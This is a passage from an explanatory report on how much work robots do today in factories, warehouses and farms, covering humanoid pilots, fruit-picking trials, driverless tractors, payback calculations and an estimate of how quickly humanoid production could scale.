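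CGTN gives a much less impressive figure, more than 98.5%, for what seems to be the same factory. Both figures are minimums, so both could be true. Over 140 hours at 310 units an hour, robots would handle about 43,000 tablets and fail about 43 times at a 99.9% success rate, or 650 times at 98.5%. One person could easily deal with 43 failures while doing another job, but 650 would mean an interruption about every 13 minutes.

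AGIBOT also sold nearly 100 wheeled robots to the car-parts supplier Fulin in 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) calls this China's first large-scale commercial deployment of its kind. A purchase this large shows that Fulin expected the robots to be useful, but it came with no figures on their output.

The evidence from warehouses is better. Rivière and Denain found that Amazon's Vulcan robot works at close to human speed on each item and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. When Amazon unveiled Vulcan in 2025, it said the robot could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses. Vulcan is a stationary arm in a zone that people do not enter. Amazon has more than a million robots, but most have limited autonomy, so this often-quoted figure is not evidence that machines like Vulcan are common.

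Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers for customers such as the clothing company Gap, apparently faster than people do. It costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. At $400,000, a robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $20 an hour before maintenance and energy, which is close to the pay of an American warehouse worker. A Stretch that works faster than a person could pay for itself if the warehouse has enough containers to keep it busy.

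By contrast, DYNA's napkin-folding robot is reliable but slow. It folded 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. That means about five bad napkins a day, which a laundry could easily tolerate, but it also means only one napkin every 100 seconds or so. If a person folds a napkin in 30 seconds, the robot needs 24 hours to do about seven hours of human work. This could still be worthwhile if the robot is cheap, but speed is the main obstacle, and a higher success rate would hardly help.

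The largest number in the table comes from a plan by GXO, a logistics company with about 150,000 employees, to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials begin in 2027 and that the wider rollout depends on meeting agreed productivity and safety targets. If GXO deploys all 1,000, it would have about one humanoid for every 150 employees. The two companies have worked together since 2024, so they are allowing about six years to get from first tests to that ratio.

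### Counting useful work

Counting the robots that companies make is a bad way to measure what they contribute. AGIBOT itself now argues this, although it had finished its 20,000th robot in September. In October 2026 it proposed a unit called the Worken, which it defines as

Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × output compared with a person.

Ten robots that each work 20 hours at half a person's pace would produce 100 Worken, equivalent to 100 hours of human work. The definition leaves out robots that sit in storage or depend on remote control. AGIBOT (2026) calls the unit "a proposed framework". *给机器人算“绩效”* ("Calculating robots' performance") (胡, 2026) reports that the company uses the unit internally and has not yet used it to charge customers. It also mentions a rival unit, the Woten, proposed by Lu Jiwen of Tsinghua University.

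Companies can exaggerate both the hours and the comparison with a person. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, notes that the time a robot is switched on often includes interventions by operators, resets and pauses to cool down. He expects the human comparison to cause more argument, because it depends on how narrowly a company defines the task. A robot may match a person at emptying a tray that always faces the same way, but the ratio doesn't measure the person's ability to cope if somebody puts the tray down backwards.

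AGIBOT's largest total, 33,480 Worken, illustrates the problem. It comes from 300 robots entertaining visitors at a theme park in Zhuhai, or about 112 Worken per robot. The robots arrived in late September, so if the total covers the five weeks to AGIBOT's announcement, each one did the equivalent of about three hours of human work a day. The comparison with human work is also hard to interpret here. A dancing robot may attract visitors because it is not a person, which has little to do with replacing labour.

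The formula also leaves out the people who look after the robots. 胡 reports that AGIBOT started with one staff member per robot and now has one for every three, with a goal of ten robots per person by the end of the year. A better measure of the labour saved by each hour of robot work would subtract this time:

labour saved = output compared with a person − 1 / robots per minder.

A robot working at half of human pace does half an hour of human work each hour. When one person minds three robots, as at present, each robot takes up a third of an hour of that person's time, so it saves only about 0.17 hours of labour. With ten robots per person, it saves 0.4 hours. A robot working at a third of human pace saves nothing at present staffing. Reducing supervision can therefore matter more than increasing speed. AGIBOT's president, Peng Zhihui, seems to agree, and says that customers will never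 get their money back if every robot needs someone to look after it.

We can apply the same approach to Figure's pilot at BMW. If the robot worked at 84/150 of the required pace, its 1,250 hours equaled about 700 hours of human work. If it was slower only because it was waiting for cars, its hours equaled up to 1,250. A full-time American worker does around 2,000 hours a year, so the best-known humanoid deployment did roughly one-third to two-thirds of one person's annual work, before subtracting the time of the engineers who supported it. This is respectable for a first pilot, but not yet evidence of a saving.

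A unit that a robot maker calculates for itself will always be open to doubt. It would be much more informative if customers paid per unit, because they would have a reason to check the hours and dispute the comparison.

### How much manual work is left

Better robots will not reduce factory labour much if big plants have already automated most of their manual work. Siemens's Amberg plant, which makes 1,500 variants of machine controllers, has done so, and its workers monitor and control production from computers. BMW's body shop comes fairly close, since automated vehicles bring almost all material to the line.

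But the claim is wrong about large factories in general. Many workers in every large car plant still work on harnesses and interiors, and the United States employs nearly two million assemblers and fabricators, mostly in factories. The humanoid pilots are also evidence against the claim. Xiaomi built its car factory only a few years ago, with hundreds of robots, and still found nut-loading and cover-sorting jobs for humanoids to try. BMW says that sorting parts into sequence is common in car production. None of this is "thinking" work, and companies would hardly pay for these pilots if they had run out of manual jobs.

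The remaining work is spread over many different jobs, which affects the economics more than the total amount of work does. Suppose the engineering to set up a robot for a job costs $20,000, and the robot then saves $20 an hour. It needs 1,000 hours on that job to recover the cost. A station that runs two shifts all year would get there in about three months, but a workshop that makes a product for one week and then switches to another never would. If an employee could instead teach the robot by demonstration for $100, it would recover the cost in five hours.

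The case for small plants therefore rests mostly on set-up costs, which also matter for the leftover jobs in large plants. A job that keeps one person busy for two hours a day is a poor target for fixed automation, whether it is in a workshop or a BMW factory. The Economist expects flexible robots and cheaper hardware to let many firms spread production over networks of smaller plants, closer to their customers. It also expects these plants to need workers for now, and lists easier access to workers as one of their advantages.

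So far there is little evidence from small plants to support this prediction. BMW, Xiaomi, CATL and Longcheer are all large manufacturers with engineers on site. BMW had to involve its IT, safety, production and logistics departments early on, and a workshop with 20 employees has no such departments. Renting may help. GXO plans to pay for its robots as a service, and a small firm could do the same to avoid a large investment. Supervision is harder to solve, because a workshop with two robots can't divide a technician's time among many machines as a factory with 30 can. It needs either reliable remote support or an employee who can fix the robots between other jobs.

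## Robots at work on farms

Ordinary machinery removed most farm labour long before anyone built an autonomous farm robot. USDA Economic Research Service (2022) estimates that US farm output almost tripled over the seven decades to 2017 while labour use fell by nearly 80%. Each unit of output therefore took about 93% less labour in 2017 than in the late 1940s. Much of the remaining labour is in crops that people still pick by hand.

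*Farm Labor Expenses* (Zahniser, Castillo and Simnitt, 2025) uses the US Census of Agriculture to calculate the share of costs that goes to labour on each type of farm.

| Type of farm | Labour's share of costs, 1997 | Labour's share of costs, 2022 | Labour bill, 2022 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain and oilseed | 5.7% | 5.7% | 6.8 |
| Dairy | 10.5% | 13.3% | 5.8 |
| Vegetables and melons | 31.8% | 29.2% | 6.4 |
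| Fruit and nuts | 40.5% | 40.4% | 12.1 |
| Greenhouses, nurseries and flowers | 43.8% | 42.5% | 7.1 |

Grain and oilseed farms accounted for 30% of US farm sales and 13% of farm labour costs, while fruit and nut farms accounted for 6% of sales and 23% of labour costs. These figures exclude unpaid work by farmers and their families, so they probably understate the labour used on grain farms.

Most of the shares hardly moved in 25 years. Machines may still have made a difference, because wages rose and a farm can spend the same money on fewer hours. But labour's share on fruit farms rose slightly between 2012 and 2022, and we would expect it to have fallen if robots had started to replace pickers in large numbers.

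Hours of work differ even more than costs. Langemeier (2026), in *Labor Standards*, analysed the records of US crop farms. Farms of more than 2,000 acres averaged 1.7 hours of labour per acre, and those under 500 acres averaged six, according to Agri-Pulse. If an acre of corn yields 180 bushels, or about 4.6 tonnes, a large farm needs about 22 minutes of work per tonne. IATRC (2026), a research consortium on farm trade, estimates that strawberries take 118.1 million hours of work a year. With a US harvest of roughly 1.25 million tonnes, that is about 95 hours per tonne, some 250 times the figure for corn on a large farm.

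### Grain fields without drivers

In 2017 a team from Harper Adams University in England and the company Precision Decisions grew a hectare of spring barley without anyone entering the field to work the land. They converted an ordinary small tractor and combine harvester, and steered them with a drone's navigation system. The field yielded 4.5 tonnes against a predicted 5, according to the UK government's *Autonomous vehicles for farming*. UKRI's *‘Hands-free’ crop harvested by robots in world-first trial* puts the project's cost at just under £200,000. At £150 a tonne, the barley was worth about £675, so the project was a test of feasibility and far from commercially viable.

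People still planned the work and supervised the machines. During the first harvest they kept the tractor well away from the combine because, Harper Adams University explained, they had not had time to adapt it fully. A year later the tractor could drive beside the combine and collect grain on the move. Harper Adams University's *The Hands Free Hectare project completes second harvest* (2018) reports 6.5 tonnes of winter wheat and a fall in the area the seed drill missed from 2.82% to 0.35%. A larger successor, the Hands-Free Farm, later harvested nearly 9.3 tonnes of wheat per hectare, which Farmers Weekly's *Hands-Free Farm turns to drilling after good harvest* describes as above average. Low yields are therefore not holding driverless grain farming back.

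Farmers have been slow to adopt autonomous planting. *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 50 US farmers were planting autonomously in spring 2026, in a country with hundreds of thousands of grain farms. One of them was Quint Pottinger, who grows 2,000 acres of corn and soybeans in Kentucky. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) calls him the first in the country to plant his whole crop this way, but Strip-Till Farmer calls him only the first in Kentucky.

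Pottinger fitted a small John Deere tractor with a self-driving kit from the start-up Sabanto. At about 5:30 in the morning, he wakes its computer with a text message. He checks the cameras and starts the tractor by six, and it plants until around midnight. He told PBS that when the tractor finishes a field, it sends pictures to his phone and waits for him to confirm that it can cross to the next one.

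The tractor planted his 850 acres of corn in ten and a half days, or about 81 acres a day. His two much larger planters used to cover 2,000 acres in 23 days, or about 87 acres a day. One small machine nearly matched two big ones because it worked up to 18 hours a day, while the old tractors averaged six to eight. Harvesting has not changed as much, and a driver still sits in the combine.

John Deere aims to go much further. In 2024 Aaron Wetzel, a vice-president, told the Western Producer that the company wanted "to have and demonstrate" a fully autonomous system for corn and soybeans by 2030, which is a weaker promise than selling one. The clearest progress so far is in tillage, which prepares the soil. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), a Deere manager describes how a farmer drives to an already mapped field, adjusts the tool and leaves the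 tractor to work alone. The farmer starts the tractor by swiping on a phone and gets an alert if something goes wrong, according to John Deere's *Autonomy will support Deere customers across agriculture, construction, and commercial landscaping*.

Deere's newest features include hands-free baling of straw and corn stalks (AgriNews' *John Deere adds features to improve efficiencies for customers* (2026)). This is a useful but small step towards a driverless season. Tillage is also a low-risk job to automate first, because a badly tilled strip does little harm, while seed at the wrong depth can ruin part of the crop. Pottinger had trouble with seed depth until he changed gear.

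### Whether driverless grain farming pays

Economists disagree about whether driverless farm machines are worth buying. Fiechter and Strine (2026) modelled a typical Midwestern corn and soybean farm in *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?*, a Purdue University study. They found that wages would have to exceed $140 an hour before large driverless machines earned more than conventional ones, mainly because driverless machines cost more to buy and carry yearly software fees. The threshold is also high partly because there is little labour to save. The farm uses 1.7 hours of labour per acre, which costs about $43 at $25 an hour, and only part of that time is spent driving. Fiechter and Strine do think driverless machines make sense for a farmer who can't find workers at all and would otherwise leave land unplanted.

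*Autonomous arable crop production is both technically and economically feasible* (Harper Adams University, 2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. According to Robotics and Innovation, the university's researchers found that driverless equipment would let medium-sized farms grow crops at close to the lowest possible cost per tonne.

Much of the disagreement is probably about the size of the machines. A driver costs the same in a small tractor as in a large one, so farmers buy large tractors to get more work from each driver. They no longer have that reason if the tractor drives itself. Fiechter and Strine studied large machines, for which a farmer pays the full price of the equipment plus the cost of autonomy. Pottinger spent about $200,000 on a small tractor, a planter and the kit, while his old equipment had cost about $750,000. If his experience is typical, driverless machines will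 save farmers more on equipment than on wages. But this was one farm in one season, and a drought had made him unusually keen to cut costs.

### Milking and weeding

Autonomous milking robots have to handle living animals. The cow walks into a stall when she wants to, and a robotic arm finds her teats with a laser or camera and attaches the milking cups. Farms in northern Europe use many of these machines, but they are still unusual in the United States. In a 2023 survey that Zahniser and colleagues cite, 39 of 650 dairy farms in Minnesota and Wisconsin had them.

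Milking robots reduce milking time more than they reduce staff. Tse and colleagues (2018) surveyed 217 Canadian farms that had installed them. On average, farmers reported that milking time fell by 62%, from 5.2 hours a day to 2.0, while the number of employees fell only from 2.5 to 2.0. These figures are the farmers' own estimates, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. The robots don't feed cows, help with calving or care for sick animals, and someone still has to fetch the cows that don't come to be milked.

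Weeding should be easier for robots than picking, because it doesn't matter if the machine damages the weed. But on most grain farms, robots compete with herbicide, which replaced hand weeding decades ago. Deere's See & Spray system uses cameras to spray only the weeds, which saves herbicide but little labour. The company reported a saving of more than 31 million gallons of herbicide mix in 2025, according to AgTechNavigator's *John Deere highlights automation advancements, Brazilian innovation at investor day* (2025).

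Organic and vegetable farms have more to gain, since many of them still pay people to weed. But it is not yet clear that weeding robots are good business. Visitors to a University of Vermont demonstration liked the three robots but hoped the price would come down. Carbon Robotics, which sells machines that kill weeds with lasers, recently cut jobs, according to *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers* (Clarridge, 2026).

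### Picking fruit

Machines already harvest tomatoes for sauce, because bruises hardly matter when the fruit goes straight to a factory. Fruit sold fresh has to look good in a shop. Growers can shake apples off a tree and catch them, but this bruises too many, so a robot has to pick them one at a time.

The most detailed recent trial is by Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*. Their robot has two arms, one above the other, each ending in a soft suction cup. A camera locates an apple, and an arm moves to within 10 cm of it, then moves slowly forward with the suction on. The cup then turns 180 degrees to break the stem. In two commercial orchards in Washington State in October 2025, the robot succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts. Each arm took 7.53 seconds per attempt.

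An early single-arm version from the same group had succeeded 52.1% of the time, so there has been real progress, though it may have slowed. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports success rates of 80.7% and 79.7% in the group's 2024 trials. Those rates counted an apple as a success even if it took several attempts, so the 2025 result is somewhat better than this comparison suggests.

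Damage was a bigger problem than the trial's summary suggests. In Michigan, 91.2% of the apples the robot picked kept the top grade, compared with 98.0% of those that people picked and put through the same conveyors. In Washington, 11.8% to 19.1% of the robot's apples had punctures after a month in cold storage, compared with 6.5% of those that people picked and handled. About a third of the robot's apples had lost their stems, which can leave a wound where rot starts.

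The evidence is thinner for softer fruit. A strawberry robot from Washington State University blows leaves aside with a fan before it picks. *Efforts Towards Effective Robotic Strawberry Harvesting* reports that the fan raised the robot's success rate in open fields from 58.1% to 73.9%. The robot takes about 20 seconds per berry, according to GeekWire, while a person takes five to six seconds, according to ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*. A blueberry robot, *CLASP* (2026), succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts to pick from clusters. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 75% to 98%.

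| Fruit | Robot's success rate | Robot's time per fruit | Person's time per fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 80% | 7.5 seconds per arm and attempt | About 3 to 4 seconds |
| Strawberries | 74% | About 20 seconds | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Blueberries | 92% of attempts on clusters | 1.9 seconds, gripper only | 1.1 seconds |

The blueberry-picking time makes the robot look faster than it is, because researchers lined up the gripper with each cluster by hand. Even with that help, 10% of the berries the robot picked were unripe, compared with 2% for a person.

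Companies report much better results. Harvest CROO announced that its strawberry harvester had matched human performance in Florida's 2024–25 season, according to The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting*. DailyRobotics claims to pick strawberries two to three times as fast as people, according to AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*. Some of this may be true, since a purpose-built machine can easily beat a university prototype with a general-purpose arm. AgriDynamics Robotics' apple harvester reportedly needs three to four seconds per arm, about half the time of the university robot. But these claims all come from people with a stake in the robots' success, and Choices, a magazine of agricultural economics, notes that most sources find people much faster at picking strawberries.

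The British company Dogtooth had 70 robots picking strawberries commercially when Ingenia's *Fruit-picking robots* profiled it. They worked on plants grown on raised tables, where the fruit hangs over the edge and is easier to see and reach. People pick 15 to 30 kg an hour at roughly 50p a kilo, and Dogtooth expected to match that with its next model.

A person also has to move many of these robots. In the apple trial, an operator drove the tractor and adjusted the platform at every stop. The robot averaged nine attempts per stop, which yields about seven apples. With both arms working, nine attempts take around 34 seconds, while a skilled picker could pick seven apples in about 25 seconds. The operator might therefore have picked more fruit by hand. Zhu and colleagues want to put several pairs of arms on a self-driving vehicle. If that worked, the machine would pick faster and wouldn't need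 a driver.

### Why farms are hard places for robots

Leaves and branches caused several kinds of failure in the apple trial. If leaves hide most of an apple, the camera gets few depth readings from it, and the software either misses the apple or puts its centre in the wrong place. If the position is off by more than about 1.5 cm, the suction cup may not form a seal. A leaf between the cup and the skin can also break the seal. Branches can push the apple aside as the robot reaches in, or knock it off the cup as the robot pulls back. Better robot hands would not solve much of this, because the software often can't locate the fruit precisely.

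Changing light is easier to handle. Bright sun had overexposed the camera in earlier trials, so the team added a retractable sunshade and those failures disappeared. Picking soft fruit faster risks damaging it. The apple robot takes a full second to move the last few centimetres, partly to avoid knocking the apple loose before the suction takes hold.

A short season also slows learning. A factory can test a new gripper one day and an improved one the next, all year, but an apple robot that fails in late October has to wait until the next harvest, when the weather and the trees will be a little different. Ines Hanrahan, who directs the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, told Clarridge that local growers won't invest in a robot until it has been through a Washington season.

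Distance is another problem for farm robots. Sabanto's kit relies heavily on a mobile signal for accurate steering, and Pottinger uses a Starlink satellite connection as a backup. A bakery has a mechanic close by when a machine breaks, but a tractor may stop in a field far from the nearest dealer in the middle of planting. In September 2026 Deere added digital tools that help farmers diagnose and repair machines themselves (Burnette, 2026, *John Deere Expands Digital Repair Tools for Farmers*). Farmers who use them don't have to wait for a technician, but they still have to do the repair.

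### What a short season costs

Machines that work for only a few weeks a year are expensive to use. Ignoring interest, fuel and repairs,

cost per hour = price / (years of use × hours per year).

Suppose Pottinger's $200,000 set-up lasts ten years and he uses it only for 19 days of spring planting, at 18 hours a day. That is 342 hours a year, so

$200,000 / (10 × 342) ≈ $58 an hour.

A factory machine at the same price that ran 6,000 hours a year and wore out in five years would cost

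$200,000 / (5 × 6,000) ≈ $7 an hour.

The field machine costs about nine times as much per hour, though it has the same price and lasts twice as long. Pottinger also sows wheat, rye and barley in autumn, and using the machine then for another 19 days, at 12 hours a day, would bring the cost down to $35 an hour.

Autonomy also helps because a machine without a driver can work longer days. If a driver limited the same tractor to seven hours a day, it would cost $150 an hour over the 19 days and plant less than half as much. Farmers who rely on drivers therefore buy much bigger machines, which stand idle for most of the year. AgriTechTomorrow gives the example of a farm that already uses its planters fully and would have to spend another $2 million on equipment to take on 1,000 more acres. The arithmetic is sound, though the example supports Sabanto's case for small driverless tractors.

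A fruit-picking robot is likely to sit idle for more of the year than a tractor, because it can't do other jobs in winter. Contractors could use the robots for longer by moving them between regions as crops ripen, as combine crews already do when they follow the American wheat harvest north from Texas, if the robots could pick several varieties or crops.

### Indoor farms as a test

A vertical farm grows plants on stacked trays under electric lamps. It removes almost every obstacle described above: the light never changes, it doesn't rain, the machines work all year, and the workshop is in the same building. If uncontrolled conditions were all that kept farms from running with little labour, vertical farms should have done very well.

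Several of the best-known vertical farming companies have closed or filed for bankruptcy. AeroFarms filed in June 2023, Bowery Farming closed in November 2024, and Plenty filed in March 2025. AeroFarms and Plenty both emerged from bankruptcy, and Plenty stopped growing salad greens in California to concentrate on strawberries in Virginia. These companies had automated much of the work with trays, conveyors and cutting machines. Their trouble came mostly from other costs, and it got worse when interest rates rose and investors became less patient.

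Capital and electricity are both large costs. A farm that cost $50 million to build and equip, and produced 1,000 tonnes of salad a year for ten years, would have to charge $5 a kilo just to recover that money. If a kilo of lettuce takes 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, the power costs $1 at 10 cents per kWh, which the price of expensive salad can cover.

Staple foods can't bear it. A kilo of wheat contains about 4 kWh of food energy. Suppose the lamps and plants together turn 2% of the electricity into grain, which would be good. Then

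4 kWh / 0.02 = 200 kWh,

which costs $20 at the same price, for a kilo of wheat that a farmer sells for roughly 20 cents. Even if electricity became ten times cheaper, the light alone would cost ten times as much as the wheat is worth. Robots can't fix this, because it has nothing to do with labour.

Greenhouses avoid most of the problem by using sunlight, and growers have made money from them for decades, but they still need a lot of hand work. Labour makes up 42.5% of costs for greenhouses, nurseries and flower growers, the highest share in the table at the start of this section. Many nurseries grow plants outdoors, so this isn't a clean measure of greenhouses, but it suggests that enclosing crops and controlling the temperature isn't enough to automate farming.

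### Feeding people with little labour

About a quarter of a tonne of grain contains enough calories for one person for a year. At 1.7 hours of farm work per acre, growing that much takes about six minutes for corn and 20 minutes for wheat, which yields much less per acre. These figures leave out the work of making fertiliser, seed and machinery. US strawberry growing takes an estimated 21 minutes of farm work a year per American, about the same as growing a year's calories for each person in wheat.

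A general income that guaranteed only basic foods would therefore need hardly any new farm technology. Bread, pasta, beans and vegetable oil come from crops that machines already plant and harvest. Poultry and pig farms spend only about 5% of their costs on labour. Supplying fresh fruit and vegetables would require far better picking robots, unless people were willing to eat more frozen and canned produce instead.

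Automating the steps after the farm is the harder part, since farm pay is less than 5% of the labour cost of groceries. Flour mills can already run with almost no staff, but American meat plants employ around half a million people, partly because carcasses, like fruit, are soft and vary in shape. Some foods are also easier to transport without people than others. Grain is about the easiest, because it pours into a truck and out again at the mill. Strawberries have to get from the field to a shop shelf within days, through several rounds of loading and unloading, without being squashed.

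## Robot hardware: endurance, price and production capacity

A humanoid uses mostly the same kinds of parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Binder therefore expects humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars each once factories make them in similar numbers to cars. However, some of the most common humanoids still can't last through a working day, and few employers will want a robot with that limit.

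### Motors, reducers and heat

An electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque. A knee needs to turn more slowly and with more torque, so a compact gearbox called a reducer sits between the motor and the joint and trades speed for torque. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. Some joints also use a screw that turns the motor's rotation into a straight push. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and torque sensors measure the load on it. A computer combines these readings with data from cameras and motion sensors to keep the robot upright, and a battery powers everything.

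A robot's motors have to hold up its own weight as well as its load. A motor holding a robot in a crouch does no useful work, but the current in its windings still produces heat. Doubling the torque roughly quadruples that heat. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University found that their humanoid's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched.

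Understanding AI reports how this affects the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, a G1 could carry a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most and then had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes. Operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. The share of time the robot can work has risen about fourfold, from 8–14% to 33–60%, which is still only about three to five hours in an eight-hour shift.

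The G1 is probably a poor guide to the endurance of factory humanoids. Unitree designs it to be cheap, and most of its buyers are laboratories and entertainers. Figure ran its robot at BMW in ten-hour shifts, so a more expensive robot can evidently avoid the worst endurance problems.

### Batteries, falls and hidden faults

Unitree lists a battery life of about two hours for its G1, 1X lists about four for its household robot Neo, and Figure lists about five for its Figure 03. The Figure 03's battery holds 2.3 kWh and charges at 2 kW, so a full charge takes a little over an hour, and the robot could in principle work more than 19 hours a day. UBTECH, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, has a robot that swaps its own battery in about three minutes, which avoids most of the wait but requires the owner to buy spare batteries. Short battery life is therefore mostly an inconvenience in a factory,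 where a charger is always nearby, but it would matter more on a farm.

More seriously, most legged humanoids fall over if their motors lose power, and they could injure someone. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, keeps its robots in enclosures away from people. It plans to let them out once they can slow down or stop whenever a person comes close. 1X makes Neo light and flexible to reduce the harm from a fall, but still excludes families with young children from its 2026 home trials. Wheels largely solve the problem on a flat factory floor, because a wheeled robot stays upright without power. They are also cheaper than legs but can't climb stairs.

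Some faults take a long time to appear. After a while in the field, a few of Agility's robots began to fall over whenever they crouched. The company's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching began to pull a cable loose. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in, so the robot seemed fine when it stood up.

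Such faults make reliability slow to prove. To be 95% confident that a robot breaks down less than once every 1,000 hours on average, engineers need about 3,000 hours of running without a breakdown. A company with 1,000 robots could collect those hours in three hours, but the test would miss failures in parts that wear out after a month. Better AI would help engineers find the cause of a fault, but they would still have to wait for the fault to appear.

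### What humanoids cost

Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives Unitree's current list prices, excluding tax and shipping. The table compares them with earlier prices and with those of two other companies.

| Robot | Size | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 | Adult | About $90,000 | 2023 |
| Unitree H2 | Adult | $29,900 | December 2026 |
| Unitree G1 | Child | $16,000 | May 2024 |
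| Unitree G1 | Child | $13,500 | December 2026 |
| Unitree R1 Air | Child | $4,900 | December 2026 |
| 1X Neo | Adult | $20,000, or $499 a month | October 2025 |
| Tesla Optimus | Adult | $20,000 (reported target) | August 2026 |

Figure had published no price by the end of 2025. Unitree's adult-sized robot costs about two-thirds less than it did three years ago, while the G1's price has fallen only 16% in two and a half years. Judging by robot dogs, prices could fall much further. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with the cheapest models at about $1,600, although cheap robot dogs also do less.

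Factories seem to pay far more than these list prices. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590.3 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan (more than $90,000) each. That sum includes services, which factories also need. According to Understanding AI, a robot's sticker price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

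Binder gives an example of a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself in

$30,000 / (24 × $30) ≈ 42 days,

or six weeks. Binder is describing a robot that AGI controls, and his figures are much too generous for robots that companies can buy today. If the purchase price is 40% of the cost of deployment, the same robot costs $75,000 installed. At a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day, it does five hours of human work, so it needs

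$75,000 / (5 × $30) = 500 days.

This leaves out supervision and repairs. The next table adds the cost of paying people $30 an hour to look after the robots whenever they are running.

| Robot | Value of work per day | Supervision per day | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, human speed, 24 hours | $720 | None | 42 days |
| $75,000, human speed, 20 hours | $600 | None | 125 days |
| $75,000, quarter speed, 20 hours | $150 | None | 500 days |
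| The same, ten robots per person | $150 | $60 | 833 days |
| The same, three robots per person | $150 | $200 | Never |

If repairs also cost a tenth of the installed price each year, the robot in the fourth row would take about three years to pay for itself, and by then it would have run for more than 21,000 hours. A car driven at 50 km/h for that long would cover over a million kilometres, so it is far from certain that a humanoid would last long enough to earn back its cost.

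The payback period depends heavily on speed. A robot as fast as a person would pay for itself in about six months, even with one minder for every three robots. AI software that made existing robots four times faster would therefore shorten the payback period more than any plausible cut in the price of the hardware.

### Epoch AI's study of production

Denain and Rivière ask how many robots the world could make if they suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. The study starts with output in 2025.

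| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this projection very speculative, because fast growth is easy from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the trend for robot dogs more, because robot dogs already do useful inspection and security work.

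They looked at earlier surges in demand to estimate how much a new one could speed up production. The last column below shows the yearly growth factor after each surge divided by the factor before it.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
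| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they find most comparable. This leaves out the largest acceleration, for rubber, and the smallest, for drones. Drones are arguably the product most similar to a robot, so the low end of the range may be too high. But a machine that could replace most manual labour would attract far more investment than any product in the table.

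Their scenario has the surge in demand arriving at the end of 2027. By then they expect the doubling time for humanoids to have lengthened to nine months and output to be about 200,000 a year. A doubling time of nine months means growth of

2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5 times a year.

Multiplying by 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.5 and 5.5 times a year. After three years, annual output would be

200,000 × 3.5^3 ≈ 9 million to 200,000 × 5.5^3 ≈ 33 million.

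Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. They then check whether factories and parts could support it.

### Factories and reducers

The time needed to build new factories would delay growth for about the first year. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if funding is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

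The space and staff needed to mass-produce humanoids look manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, 40,000 people to build it and 40,000 to 120,000 to run it. They base the space estimate on Agility's factory in Oregon, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it could make 6,000, but it now makes only 150 to 500. Weak demand may explain the low output, but nobody has yet shown that a humanoid factory can be as productive as the estimate requires.

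Most parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are the main exception. The design in the study uses six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hips, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, so

3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year, because the world makes about 2 million reducers a year and each robot needs four. Both limits assume that humanoids get the entire supply, but they would compete for it with robotic arms, which typically have six joints. If each joint needs a reducer, building 570,000 arms a year takes up to 3.4 million, so building many humanoids quickly could reduce production of the arms that factories already rely on.

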